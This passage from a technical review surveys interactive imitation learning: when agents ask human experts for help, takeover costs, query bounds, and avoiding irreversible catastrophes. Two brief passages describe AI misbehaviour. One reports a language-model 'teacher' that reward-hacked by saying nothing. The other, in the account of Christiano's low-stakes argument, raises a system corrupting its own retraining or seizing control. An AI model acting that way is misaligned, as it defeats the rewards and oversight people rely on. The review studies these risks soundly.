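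CRSAIL sends its queries after a run has ended, so the expert can answer them all in one sitting, but nobody steps in while the run is going wrong.

The table shows how many labels three of these methods used, as a share of DAgger's total for the same number of training steps. Each figure is an average over 25 runs, and trained policies served as the experts.

| Simulated task | EnsembleDAgger | ThriftyDAgger | CRSAIL |
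|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a double pendulum | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Pushing an object with a robot arm | 54% | 65% | 28% |
| Hopping on one leg | 86% | 28% | 37% |

No trigger was best on every task. CRSAIL did worse than ThriftyDAgger at hopping. The expert itself usually fell after a few hops, so its data included failures and a familiar state was not necessarily safe. On the pushing task, only one in five ThriftyDAgger runs that started from the largest set of demonstrations reached the expert's level, even with a target query rate of 40 percent.

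These totals also overstate the saving from selective methods, because DAgger goes on labeling every state after the agent has become as good as the expert. On the pendulum task with 10,000 demonstrated states, DAgger used 15,508 labels in total and CRSAIL used 784, a saving of 95 percent. But to reach the expert's level, DAgger needed 642 labels and CRSAIL needed 466, a saving of 27 percent. This was CRSAIL's least favorable result on that task. With 5,000 demonstrated states, DAgger needed 3,306 labels to reach the expert's level and CRSAIL needed 233. Still, anyone who tested a DAgger agent regularly and stopped when it was good enough could get part of the saving in the table.

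### The price of an interruption

A person who is doing something else when a query arrives has to stop, take control and work out what is going on. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, include this in their measure of the human burden:

B = L·C + D.

C is the number of times control passes between human and robot, in either direction, and D is the number of actions the person takes. L is the time one switch takes, measured in actions. Ten two-action takeovers take the time of 20L + 20 actions in total, while two ten-action takeovers take only 4L + 20.

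In the ten-minute drive described earlier, four takeovers of six seconds each produced 120 labels. Each takeover requires two switches of control. If each switch takes five seconds, or 25 steering commands, the total burden is 8 × 25 + 120 = 320 commands. A single 24-second takeover produces the same number of labels with a burden of 2 × 25 + 120 = 170 commands.

SafeDAgger tends to produce many short takeovers, because its second network may hand control back as soon as it predicts a small error. LazyDAgger uses two thresholds to prevent this. The robot requests help when its predicted difference from the expert exceeds the upper threshold, and takes control back only when the difference is below the lower one. During a takeover, the program can measure this difference directly, by comparing the person's action with the one the policy would have chosen, instead of predicting it. During training,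 LazyDAgger adds noise to the person's actions so that each takeover covers a wider range of states.

On three simulated robots, LazyDAgger reduced switches by 79, 56 and 46 percent compared with SafeDAgger, and both methods used roughly a tenth of DAgger's labels. LazyDAgger's longer takeovers sometimes required more labels than SafeDAgger's, so Hoque and colleagues calculated how long a switch must take for the reduction in switches to outweigh the extra labels. The break-even switch times were 0, 4.3 and 7.6 actions. At five commands a second, 7.6 actions take about a second and a half, and few people could put down other work and take over a car that quickly.

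They also tested the switching rules on a real robot that had to smooth, align and fold a piece of fabric. The policy had learned from 20 demonstrations and learned nothing more during the test. A person helped by clicking on a screen to show where to grip the fabric and where to pull it. The table gives totals for ten trials with each rule.

| | Successes | Switches | Human actions | Burden if L = 1 | Burden if L = 10 |
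|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 0 | – | – | – | – |
| SafeDAgger's rule | 2 | 53 | 34 | 87 | 564 |
| LazyDAgger's rule | 8 | 21 | 43 | 64 | 253 |

LazyDAgger's rule required nine more human actions but 32 fewer switches, so it saved human time if a switch took more than about 0.28 times as long as an action. It also succeeded four times as often, because the person stayed in control long enough to get past the difficult stage. This difference is large, though ten trials is a small sample.

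The experiments show how quick a switch would have to be for short takeovers to make sense, but not how long a switch actually takes, since Hoque and colleagues left L as a free parameter and didn't time people. Their formula also leaves out the time people spend watching, because it assumes the robot can pause until help arrives. A robot can pause while handling crumpled fabric on a table, but a car at speed needs a driver who is already paying attention.

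### When a person decides

HG-DAgger, the takeover method of Kelly and colleagues, doesn't depend on the agent recognizing its own mistakes, so the overseer can respond to dangers the agent can't detect. But the overseer has to watch every step of the ten-minute drive, and the 120 labels cover only 4 percent of those steps.

People also differ in when they step in. In *How to Guide Your Learner*, Liu and colleagues argue that this makes human timing unreliable, and they derive a rule for when a takeover is worthwhile. The expert should step in if the learner's action would reduce the expected reward by more than a threshold p, assuming that the expert acts from then on. The rule ignores differences that don't matter, such as a preference for one of two empty lanes. With it, the shortfall is at most

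pH + δεH²,

where δ is the share of training steps on which the expert steps in and ε is the learner's error rate on the data from those steps. The first term is the price of letting small mistakes pass. For a task of 1,000 steps with p = 0.01, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, each term is 10 and the limit is 20. If the expert controls every step, δ is 1 and p is 0. The limit is then 10,000, which is useless because the run has at most 1,000 to lose.

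Applying this rule exactly, however, requires knowing the expert's action and the value of both choices at every step. A program can supply these, but a person who had to would save no effort. For human overseers, the rule is more useful as advice to ignore harmless differences.

### Counting every watched step

In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) try to use an expert's judgment without requiring the expert to watch constantly. In their method, AIM, the expert watches only the first two runs and takes over when necessary. A network then learns to score actions by how likely the expert would be to step in. In states where the expert took control, it learns a score of −1 for the expert's action, and +1 for the agent's action if the two differ by more than a set amount. Training also passes high scores back to earlier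 steps, so the score can rise before a mistake. When the score crosses a threshold, the agent asks for help, and the expert stays in control until their actions nearly match. As the agent improves, its actions get lower scores and it asks less often.

Cai and colleagues compared methods in a driving simulator with heavy traffic, giving each 2,000 steps of expert involvement. Every training step counts toward that limit when the human decides when to step in, because the expert has to watch throughout, but only the steps under expert control count when the agent decides. PVP (Proxy Value Propagation), another takeover method, learns a value function meant to reduce takeovers.

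| Method | Who decides | Labels | All training steps | Successful test drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | Nobody | 2,000 | 2,000 | 33% |
| HG-DAgger | Human | 900 | 2,000 | 61% |
| PVP | Human | 400 | 2,000 | 62% |
| EnsembleDAgger | Agent | 2,000 | 3,600 | 60% |
| ThriftyDAgger | Agent | 2,000 | 9,500 | 58% |
| AIM | Agent | 1,900 | 7,700 | 82% |

AIM nearly matched the expert, which succeeded in 84 percent of its drives. In a second test, where an agent had to find its way through four rooms, AIM reached a 63 percent success rate with only about 400 labels, compared with 42 percent for ThriftyDAgger and 20 percent for HG-DAgger.

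In the driving test, PVP, which relies on human takeovers, achieved the same success as the two older query methods with a fifth as many labels. Neither approach has an advantage once the steps the human watched are counted too. Letting the agent ask for help saved time only when it had a better way of choosing when to ask.

This way of counting assumes that the expert can do something else during the 5,800 steps when the AIM agent drives alone. That is reasonable in a simulator. In a real car with a safety driver, AIM's training would take 7,700 steps of attention, almost four times as many as HG-DAgger's, and the experiment doesn't show how well HG-DAgger would have done with that much time. The count also leaves out the effort of switching. The expert was a neural network, which never loses concentration, so the results have yet to be confirmed with people.

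### How few questions could be enough?

Suppose a car should brake when the gap ahead falls below a certain distance between 0 and 100 meters, and a learner must find that distance to within 10 centimeters. It needs on the order of 1,000 randomly chosen examples. If it can choose which gaps to ask about, it can start at 50 meters, go on to 25 or 75, and halve the range with each answer, so ten answers are enough. This is *active learning*, and in favorable cases it reduces the number of labels from order 1/ε to order log(1/ε), where ε is the allowed error rate.

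Judah and colleagues' RAIL algorithm applies the idea to imitation. In each round, the learner runs its current policy in a simulator to collect unlabeled states, and an active learning method chooses which of them to show the expert. The policy trained on the expert's answers then supplies the states for the next round. RAIL runs one round for each step in the task. A policy that gets the first step right reaches the right second state, so each round tends to extend the part of the run where the policy matches the expert.

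For a task with horizon H and an allowed shortfall of Δ, this reduces the number of labels from order H³/Δ to order

H·log(H³/Δ).

Judah and colleagues write T for H and ε for Δ. With 100 steps and a shortfall of 0.01, the comparison is 100 million labels against about 1,800, ignoring constants. A shortfall of 0.01 is a very strict target, since a run can earn up to 100. With a shortfall of 1, the figures are 1 million and about 1,400.

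The figure of 100 million also comes from an older analysis of behavior cloning. Under the later bound by Foster and colleagues, cloning needs roughly 10,000 demonstrations, or 1 million recorded pairs, for the strict target, if we again ignore constants and the size of the policy class. RAIL's advantage is then about 500 to 1 instead of more than 50,000 to 1.

This saving assumes that the expert always gives the same answer in a given state, that the learner's candidate policies include the expert's, and that the time spent running the simulator isn't counted. The most important assumption is that the states on which plausible candidates disagree become rarer as the candidates improve, so that each answer settles many other cases. This is true of the braking distance, where one answer rules out half the range, but not of the packing machine described earlier, where the right choice for one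 product reveals nothing about the next. When active learning saves no labels, RAIL can need H times as many as the older bound for cloning, or 10 billion in this example, because it has to reach a lower error rate in each round.

Judah and colleagues' practical version, RAIL-DA, asks the expert one question at a time and keeps all the answers. It scores each state by multiplying how much a committee of five policies disagrees about it by how common such states are in the policies' runs, then asks about the state with the highest score. If it ignored how common states are, the learner might keep asking about a bicycle that is already falling over, when no answer can help.

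#### When the expert's answers are noisy

Halving the range fails if answers can be wrong, since one wrong answer eliminates the truth. Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, assume only that the right action is the expert's most likely answer. The *margin* in a state is the gap between the probabilities of the expert's two most likely answers. Their algorithm, RAVIOLI, queries the expert when its estimate of this margin is small compared with its uncertainty, which means that a candidate consistent with the earlier answers might select a different action.

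If the margin is at least m in every state that the right policy visits, the total number of questions is at most of order

H²·d·log|F|/m²,

leaving out smaller factors. |F| is the number of candidate models for each step. The *eluder dimension*, d, is roughly the length of the longest sequence of states in which the earlier answers never settle the next one. With 100 steps, a million candidates, d = 10 and m = 0.5, the bound is about 5.5 million questions. That is a great many, but apart from logarithmic factors, the total stays the same however many runs the agent makes, so the questions eventually become rare.

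The margin matters only in states the right policy would visit. This suits human experts, who may know exactly what to do in normal traffic but hesitate in an emergency that a bad driver has created. Each visit the right policy makes to a state with a smaller margin can add on the order of H questions.

The dependence on d can be severe. For a simpler problem with one decision per round, Sekhari and colleagues construct a case with 1 million rounds and 1,000 candidates. If each answer could rule out half the candidates, a learner would need about ten questions. In their case, any method that asks fewer than about 1,000 questions can make on the order of 1,000 extra mistakes.

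All these results apply to agents that can start again after a bad run. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, point out that a driving agent with only one car cannot start again after crashing it.

### Agents that are confidently wrong

In two of the ten fabric trials with LazyDAgger's rule and three of the ten with SafeDAgger's, the robot failed because it didn't ask for help when its action was far from the right one. LazyDAgger had no other failures, and its longer takeovers couldn't prevent these two because no takeover began. Firouzkouhi and colleagues left LazyDAgger out of their comparison partly because it often stopped asking for help and stopped improving in pilot runs.

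Disagreement among copies can also be an unreliable sign of danger. In one of Cai and colleagues' simulated drives, the car ahead suddenly turned right and the expert saw a need to intervene, but the copies' disagreement stayed below the threshold. In another, their disagreement rose above the threshold on a curve the agent could handle. Agents trained with EnsembleDAgger and ThriftyDAgger took longer than agents trained with AIM to match the expert in situations that called for hard braking or a sharp turn.

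The theory avoids this problem by assuming that the expert's policy is among the candidates and that the expert's answers are reliable. That policy then survives every elimination, so when all the surviving candidates agree, they must be right. A real ensemble may consist of five networks trained on much the same data, and all five can share a mistake. Judah and colleagues extend their analysis to cases where no candidate matches the expert, but the guarantee then weakens quickly. If the best candidate errs once in a million states, the bound for a 100-step task allows a loss of 1, however many questions the learner asks.

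Each trigger misses different failures. CRSAIL can catch an agent that is confident in an unfamiliar state, but it won't trigger a query in a familiar state where the policy has learned the wrong action. AIM learns from cases where the expert stepped in without being asked, which makes it better at recognizing similar ones, but after the first two runs nobody is watching for new kinds of danger.

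An agent may ask for help rarely because it has learned the task or because it fails to notice its errors. Gao and colleagues warn that fewer interventions may reduce cost, but that withholding necessary help can undermine safety. To tell the two kinds of agent apart, someone has to check states in which the agent didn't ask. Li and Zhang's Stagger does this automatically because it picks the states to label at random, regardless of the agent's confidence. But if the agent errs in 1 percent of states, about 99 of every 100 labels only confirm the action it would have taken.

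## What does help cost when a mistake cannot be undone?

If a mistake cannot be undone, an agent has to ask for help before acting whenever it might be badly wrong. Theorists have proved that such an agent can stay almost as safe as the person it asks while asking steadily less often. But the proven upper bounds on the number of questions are too high to use for planning the human work.

### Learning without restarts

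When a kart falls off the track in Super Tux Kart, the game puts it back and the learner loses a few seconds. Almost every guarantee described so far relies on restarts like this to limit the damage from a mistake to one run. Without restarts, a mistake can ruin everything that follows. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a sales representative who emails potential clients. An agent that offends a client while learning this job can't start the relationship again, and no simulation could prepare it for everything clients might want.

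In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) uses a small example to show why trial and error can't solve this problem. In one world, action a earns a reward of 1 at every step, while action b leads to a trap, a state with no reward and no exit. In another world, the actions are swapped. If an agent can restart, it can use one run to find out which world it is in. Otherwise it has to guess, and any rule it follows will do badly in at least one of the worlds.

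Some analyses avoid the problem of irreversible mistakes by comparing the agent only with the best it could still do from its current state. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) object in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that an agent in a trap then counts as successful, because no action could help it any more. Kosoy adds that algorithms with the usual guarantees eventually enter every trap they encounter, since they explore by trying actions at random.

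### When each mistake is cheap

The essay *low stakes alignment*, by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes the opposite case. A situation is low-stakes if no handful of decisions matters much, so only average behavior over a long period is important. People can then let the system make mistakes, collect data on them and retrain it before the damage adds up.

The formal version uses two quantities. The most that one bad decision can cost, if the system behaves well from then on, is ρ. This is almost the same as the recoverability μ. The delay before new data can change the system's behavior, counted in decisions, is k. The goal is to keep the total loss over T decisions within the order of

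ρk√T.

Suppose each decision is worth up to 1, ρ is 1, and retraining takes 1,000 decisions. The formula then allows a loss of a million over a million decisions, which is their total value. The allowed loss falls to 10 percent of the total value over 100 million decisions and to 1 percent over 10 billion. But if a single decision could lose a million, the formula would allow a loss of 10 trillion over 100 million decisions, or 100,000 times their total value.

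In the low-stakes case, covariate shift does little harm. The system performs badly for a while in unfamiliar states, but its mistakes there become training data. Reviewers only have to judge a sample of decisions, and they can do so afterwards. Christiano's argument assumes that the system can't corrupt its own retraining or seize control faster than people can respond. The mathematical guarantee also requires a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, though Christiano expects neural networks to behave similarly. Even when each decision is low-stakes, thousands of small changes that nobody understands can add up to a disaster.

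Another essay, *reliable prediction*, considers a system that predicts how a person would answer a question, in a setting where one wrong prediction can cause a catastrophe. The system has to detect when a prediction may be unreliable and get a human answer instead. The person therefore has to answer before the system acts, and checking a random sample of predictions is not enough.

### An imitator that underestimates

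Cohen and colleagues designed an agent for settings where a mistake cannot be undone. It learns during a single run that never ends, and its state is the whole history so far. The expert, whom they call the demonstrator, may act partly at random. The agent starts with a possibly infinite list of candidate models of the demonstrator and gives each a prior weight, with the weights adding up to 1. At every step, the agent does the following:

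1. It updates the weights using the demonstrator's past actions. A candidate gains weight if it gave those actions a higher probability than the other candidates did. The updated weights are called the posterior.
2. It ranks the candidates by weight and decides which to take seriously. A candidate stays in if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the candidates above it. The designer chooses α, a number between 0 and 1.
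3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of these serious candidates gives to it.
4. It takes each action with that lowest probability. If the candidates disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the agent uses the leftover probability to ask the demonstrator, who then chooses the action.

Suppose a car has three candidate models of its driver, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. They give braking a probability of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, and the only alternative is carrying on. With α = 0.2, the car excludes the third model because its weight is too low. It takes each action with the lowest probability that either remaining model gives it, so it brakes with probability 0.7, carries on with probability 0.1 and asks with the remaining probability of 0.2. With α = 0.05, the car includes all three models, so it brakes with probability 0.2, carries on with probability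 0.1 and asks with probability 0.7.

As long as the true model of the demonstrator is among the serious candidates, the agent is never more likely to choose an action by itself than the demonstrator would be to choose it. The agent therefore has zero probability of choosing by itself an action the demonstrator would never take in that state.

#### Why not use the average?

An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages the candidates' probabilities, so an action remains possible if any candidate allows it. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* how this can go wrong when further training rewards the imitator for results. They had a language model play a teacher and rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive, while limiting how far it could depart from the original model. The teacher learned to say nothing, because the student then often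 said nothing either, and an empty reply earned half the maximum reward.

At the stricter limit, the teacher could commit itself to behavior that the original model gave a probability of about 1 in 22,000. The researchers doubt that real teachers would respond with repeated silence even that often. The original model couldn't rule such behavior out, and the reward made it common. An imitator that uses the lowest probability would avoid this, but it would sometimes have no acceptable action left and have to ask for help.

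#### How fast the questions become rare

Let θₜ be the probability of asking at step t, and w the prior weight of the true model. Cohen and colleagues prove that, however long the run lasts, the expected sum of θₜ³ is at most

A·(24/w + 12)/α³,

where A is the number of available actions. Since the sum is finite, the agent can't keep asking at a constant rate forever. It can still ask an unlimited number of questions in total. For example, if θₜ were 1/√t, the cubes would add up to only about 2.6, but the agent would ask about 2,000 questions in the first million steps and 20,000 in the first 100 million.

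The true model stays among the serious candidates throughout the run with probability at least 1 − α/w. For 99 percent confidence, α must be a hundredth of w, and the limit on the sum then grows roughly with the fourth power of 1/w. With 1,000 equally weighted candidates and two actions, the limit is about 5 × 10¹⁹. An agent making five decisions a second could ask for help at every step for 300 billion years without exceeding it.

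A period of pure demonstration at the start can help. If half of the remaining weight belongs to candidates that confidently predict the wrong next action, one observation roughly doubles the true model's weight. Twenty such observations could raise it from one in a million to nearly 1. But if each observation rules out only one candidate, the true model's weight barely changes, and the person spends time for little gain.

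#### How unlikely events stay unlikely

Cohen and colleagues also prove that an event extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge remains unlikely with the agent in charge. The proof assumes that the true model stays among the serious candidates and that actions have the same effects whoever chooses them. Unlike the usual bounds, it doesn't require a limit on how bad the event could be.

The guarantee is very weak, however, for events that are merely rare. With just two equally weighted candidates, two actions, α = 0.005 and a run of 100 steps, the bound on the event's probability is below 1, and therefore informative, only if the demonstrator's own probability of causing the event is below about 10⁻⁹²⁰⁰.

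For short runs, a simple argument gives a tighter bound. At each step, either the agent chooses the action or it asks the demonstrator to choose, so any action is at most twice as likely as it would be with the demonstrator alone. Over 100 steps, this multiplies the probability of any event by at most 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Neither bound offers much reassurance about an accident that the demonstrator causes once in a million runs, but both give useful protection against things the demonstrator would never do.

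#### The travel agency

Cohen and colleagues tested the agent on an invented travel agency with three demanding clients. When a client wants a restaurant, the demonstrator answers four yes-or-no questions, such as whether it should have a Michelin star. For each client and question, the demonstrator says yes with a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. With three possible probabilities for each of the 12 pairs of client and question, there are 3¹², or 531,441, candidate models. Clients leave if the recommendations clearly don't match their tastes. For example, a client who always wants a Michelin star leaves the first time the agency suggests a restaurant without one.

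In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, with α = 10⁻¹⁴, the agent asked about 487 questions per run on average, or 1.5 percent of all steps, and no client ever left. But on most steps nobody wanted a restaurant and all the candidates agreed there was nothing to do. Clients made requests on about three eighths of the steps, so the demonstrator handled about 4 percent of the requests.

The agent did far better than the theorem guarantees. If all the candidates started with equal weight, the limit on the sum of θₜ³ would be about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The low number of questions suggests that the bound is loose, but the example was also very favorable, because the true demonstrator was one of the candidates and the agent could learn each of the 12 probabilities separately instead of comparing half a million models.

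Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no computer model will match a real human demonstrator exactly, and that they have no general method for choosing α, which depends on the unknown weight of the true model. The method also requires too much computation for realistic sets of candidates. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues call it intractable and describe finding a workable approximation as an open problem. A small ensemble of networks might be a start, but they hesitate to recommend one where catastrophes are possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers every important possibility.

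### Asking a mentor to avoid catastrophe

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, take a different approach that doesn't need a posterior. They define a catastrophe as any irreparable harm, which includes a crashed vehicle or a serious medical error. Let pₜ be the probability that the agent's action at step t avoids catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Its chance of getting through the whole run is the product

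p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T.

The mentor is an expert who, when asked, shows the agent the right action before it acts. The agent's regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's, both calculated for the states the agent encounters. The agent never observes pₜ, since in real life people see only whether a catastrophe happened.

The probability of avoiding catastrophe is the product of the probabilities at each decision, so an agent with a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per decision has only a 37 percent chance of surviving 10,000 decisions. Total regret therefore has to approach zero, which is a much stricter target than in ordinary online learning, where only the average regret per step has to.

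#### Familiar and unfamiliar states

The agent can act alone only if it can carry over what it learned in one state to similar ones. Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume that it can, and call this *local generalization*. If the agent copies what the mentor did in another state, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the mentor's by at most a constant L times the distance between the two states. In their example, spots of 3 and 3.1 millimeters on an X-ray probably carry a similar risk of cancer if everything else is alike.

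In the version from the 2025 paper, the agent works as follows.

1. Draw a proposed action from a weighted vote among the candidate policies.
2. Find the nearest stored state in which the mentor took the same action.
3. If it is farther away than a threshold ε, ask the mentor, do what the mentor does, and store the answer.
4. Otherwise, take the proposed action.
5. On a random sample of steps, ask the mentor anyway and use the answers to adjust the weights of the vote.

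CRSAIL, the novelty trigger for robots, also measures distances to labeled states. But this agent compares its current state only with those in which the mentor took the action the agent is about to take, so a familiar state doesn't make every action acceptable.

In the proof, the random questions keep wrong proposals rare, and the distance check limits the risk added by each wrong action to Lε. With L = 1, ε = 0.001 and 20 wrong actions, the agent adds at most about 2 percentage points to the mentor's risk of catastrophe.

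For a run of T steps in which n numbers describe each state, Plaut and colleagues set ε to T^(−1/(n+1)). The share of steps on which the agent asks and its total regret then both shrink in proportion to

T^(−1/(2n+2)),

apart from constants and logarithms. It may seem odd that the total risk falls as the run gets longer. This happens because the designer knows T in advance and sets a stricter threshold for a longer run.

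#### How many questions come early

The rate depends heavily on n. The table shows the share of steps on which the agent asks for help, ignoring constants and logarithms, and the run length at which that share falls to 1 percent.

| Numbers describing a state | Share asked, 1 million steps | Share asked, 1 billion steps | Steps needed for 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 0.6% | 10⁸ |
| 10 | 53% | 39% | 10⁴⁴ |
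| 100 | 93% | 90% | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

Even ALVINN's tiny camera image contained 960 numbers. A good encoding might describe the road with far fewer, but with ten numbers the mentor would still have to answer more than half of the first million questions. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the number of queries is "only barely sublinear" when n is large. The agent needs so many because it starts with no data and has to cover the whole space of states with the mentor's answers. They expect an initial set of recordings to reduce the number considerably, but they haven't proved by how much.

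#### What fails without the assumptions

Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that local generalization alone isn't enough to keep an agent safe if it asks for help on a vanishing share of steps. If the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, such an agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor is perfectly safe.

In the proof, the state is a number between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into many sections. Each section has its own right action, which the agent can't infer from the others. Suppose there are 100,000 sections, and the agent makes 100 million decisions but asks only 10,000 questions. It then has to guess in at least 90,000 sections. With L = 1, a wrong guess adds an average of only 1 in 400,000 to the risk. But the agent makes about 45 million wrong guesses, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about e⁻¹¹², or practically zero.

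The positive result therefore requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class of limited complexity. Depending on how complexity is measured, the states may also need to be somewhat random, so that they don't keep falling exactly where the agent is wrong.

Without local generalization, a single departure from the mentor's action could be fatal in any state, even a familiar one. The agent would have to avoid every mistake, which Plaut, Zhu and Russell show is impossible even for policy classes of limited complexity. The method also needs an exact measure of the distance between states. When the state is a camera image or a half-written program, this amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has.

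#### Earning rewards as well as staying safe

An agent that avoids catastrophe may still be useless, so the 2025 paper extends the result to agents that collect rewards where some changes cannot be undone. It compares the total reward of an agent and a mentor who start from the same state and then act separately. If the agent falls into a trap, its shortfall includes all the reward the mentor goes on to earn.

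Plaut and colleagues prove that the shortfall is at most T + 1 times the bound on the risk that the agent adds. If an algorithm adds at most 0.001 to the risk in a run of a million steps worth up to 1 each, it loses at most about 1,000. The average loss per step goes to zero as T grows. This worst-case guarantee holds even when the world has infinitely many states, but the number of questions is the same as in the table.

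### Learning to do better than the advisor

The agents described so far aim only to match the person they ask, but Kosoy's agent can outperform its advisor. The advisor has to avoid traps in every state and take the best long-term action with at least some small probability ε, but may otherwise perform badly.

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about how the world works and how the advisor behaves, and drops those that become too improbable. From time to time, it picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action must be safe, because the advisor never enters traps. If not, the agent delegates the step to the advisor and learns from the result.

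Kosoy measures the length of the task by how far ahead rewards still matter. If this horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on the number of delegations grows tenfold and the bound on lost reward grows a thousandfold. These rates are much better than those of Plaut and colleagues, but they apply only when the numbers of states and hypotheses are finite.

They also take a long time to become useful. With ten hypotheses, four actions and an advisor who picks the best action at least a tenth of the time, the bound on lost reward falls below 10 percent only at a horizon of about 300 billion steps, even if we ignore a constant and assume that ordinary mistakes lose almost no reward. At five decisions a second, that is about 2,000 years.

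### The price of never being wrong

A stricter requirement is that the agent act without asking only when it is certain of the best action. Hanneke, Yang and colleagues (2025) call such an agent reliable in *Reliable Active Apprenticeship Learning*. They prove that the eluder dimension of the policy class, which also appears in the bound for RAVIOLI, determines the smallest possible number of questions.

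This requirement can greatly increase the number of questions in the braking example from the discussion of active learning, where ten well-chosen ones were enough. A reliable car has to deal with gaps as they occur. Suppose the first gap is 100 meters and each later one is 10 centimeters shorter. Each time the driver answers "don't brake yet," the next gap is still uncertain, so the car may have to ask about 1,000 questions. The policies are as simple as before, but the car needs more questions because it can neither choose them nor risk a guess.

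### How safe does the mentor have to be?

All these guarantees are relative to the mentor's own performance. If a mentor has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe at each decision, the chance of getting through a million decisions without one is 37 percent, and an agent with no regret does no better. To raise that chance to 99 percent, the mentor's risk has to be about one in 100 million per decision. Plaut, Zhu and Russell argue that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, it may be better to avoid the application.

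Kosoy's condition is demanding in a different way, because the advisor must be safe in every possible state, including states only a struggling agent would reach. Cohen and colleagues assume less, since their agent only needs to resemble the demonstrator. But if the demonstrator sometimes causes accidents, an agent that imitates it faithfully will too.

The models also assume that the answer arrives before anything else happens, so they don't fit tasks that can't pause, such as driving at speed.

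### When nobody is available

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, consider an agent with no mentor. They argue that a human supervisor for every deployed system may be impractical, and that an agent may have to stay safe by itself until help arrives. At each step, their agent can either follow an existing policy that works well in familiar situations or abstain, which always earns zero. Following the policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount.

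If very unfamiliar situations are common enough, an agent that always acts on the first step can have an infinite expected loss. But if every situation is far from the familiar ones, an agent can't safely find out whether acting would earn a reward, so it has to abstain forever and may miss every reward. Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut prove that an agent can explore cautiously, starting near what it knows, and its average regret will approach zero when situations arrive independently from a fixed source. As in the work with mentors, learning becomes much slower as the number of dimensions grows.

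Abstaining removes the human labor, but it only works if the agent has a safe way to do nothing. An agent that drafts emails can leave one unsent, but a car in the fast lane can't stop steering. The agent also doesn't learn what would have happened if it had acted, whereas asking a mentor at least produces a label.

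## How good are the corrections that people give?

Most of the bounds so far assume an expert who answers at once and is right, or at least right more often than not. People who supervise robots tend to step in late, and in one recent study their corrections were only somewhat better than what the robot was about to do. More labels can make up for only some of these faults.

### Eight people and a learning robot

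*Q-OIL*, published in November 2026, recorded how eight people supervised a simulated robot arm while it learned three short lifting, placing and assembly tasks. Each person supervised one training run per task. The 24 runs contained about 2,000 attempts and 200,000 steps, and people controlled the arm for about 40,000 of those steps. They watched two camera views and took over with a 3D mouse that moved the gripper and opened or closed it. The robot learned through trial and error guided by a reward for success (reinforcement learning), and the human actions became part of its training data.

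To judge these actions, the researchers first trained a separate reference policy and two functions for each task. V\*(s) estimates the expected reward from state s if the reference policy acts from then on, and Q\*(s, a) estimates it if action a comes first. The only reward is 1 for success, and each step of delay multiplies its value by 0.99. A state 50 steps from success is worth about 0.61 and a state 100 steps away about 0.37, so each value corresponds to a number of steps from success.

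People usually stepped in after the robot's recent progress, measured by V\*, had leveled off or fallen. They did not seem to be reacting to single bad actions, since the robot's choices scored nearly the same on Q\* just before a takeover as at other times. The researchers fitted a rule that makes a takeover more likely once V\* has dropped by more than 0.158 in nine steps. For a robot 50 steps from success, that drop is like being set back to 80 steps, so the rule mostly detects lost ground rather than a standstill. On held-out data, it caught 61 percent of the interventions, compared with 45 percent for a rule based on single bad actions. But only 17.5 percent of its alarms were correct, so much of the timing of interventions remains unexplained.

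People may wait on purpose to see how things develop, or they may notice the first bad action but need a moment to react. In either case, progress would fall before the takeover. The learner gets no label for the state where the trouble began.

The human action had a higher Q\* than the robot's in 51.8 to 69.9 percent of corrections, compared with the 50 percent expected from choosing between the two at random. The ratio of steps left after the human action to steps left after the best action averaged 3.16 for interventions and 1.91 for ordinary demonstrations. One small arm movement should rarely triple the remaining time, so a few large mistakes, or errors in Q\* itself, may have raised the average. Of whole takeovers, 83.0 percent made slower progress than the reference policy would have, and 30.1 percent left the robot further from success.

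People also seemed to steer toward different solutions from the robot's. In the states where people had intervened, the fully trained robot chose other actions, whose values under Q\* were at least as high. Since people and robot both succeeded about 70 to 80 percent of the time, the researchers conclude that they did the task in different ways, such as grasping an object from the left or the right. This is plausible, but Q\* was trained by reinforcement learning, as the robot was, so its values may be biased toward the robot's approach.

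For all eight participants, progress was lower before takeovers, and interventions had a higher cost than demonstrations. If people were equally likely to lean either way, all eight would show a given pattern in only one of 256 studies. This is good evidence that the tendencies are common among similar people, although, at 95 percent confidence, as many as three in ten could still be exceptions. The 40,000 recorded steps don't make up for the small number of people, because each person's steps resemble one another. All eight had operated robots remotely before, and they used simplified controls in a simulator, so the percentages may be quite different for driving or for correcting an agent that writes software.

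### Corrections as hints

The method in *Q-OIL* treats a correction as a sign that an action is worth exploring, rather than as an action to copy exactly.

1. The robot acts, and the person takes over at will. Every step under human control earns a small bonus, 0.025 in the simulated tasks.
2. One network, the task critic, learns to predict the reward from success alone.
3. A second network, the optimistic critic, adds the bonus for the current step but relies on the task critic for the value of everything that follows.
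4. Training moves the policy toward actions that the optimistic critic rates highly, and slightly toward copying the corrections.

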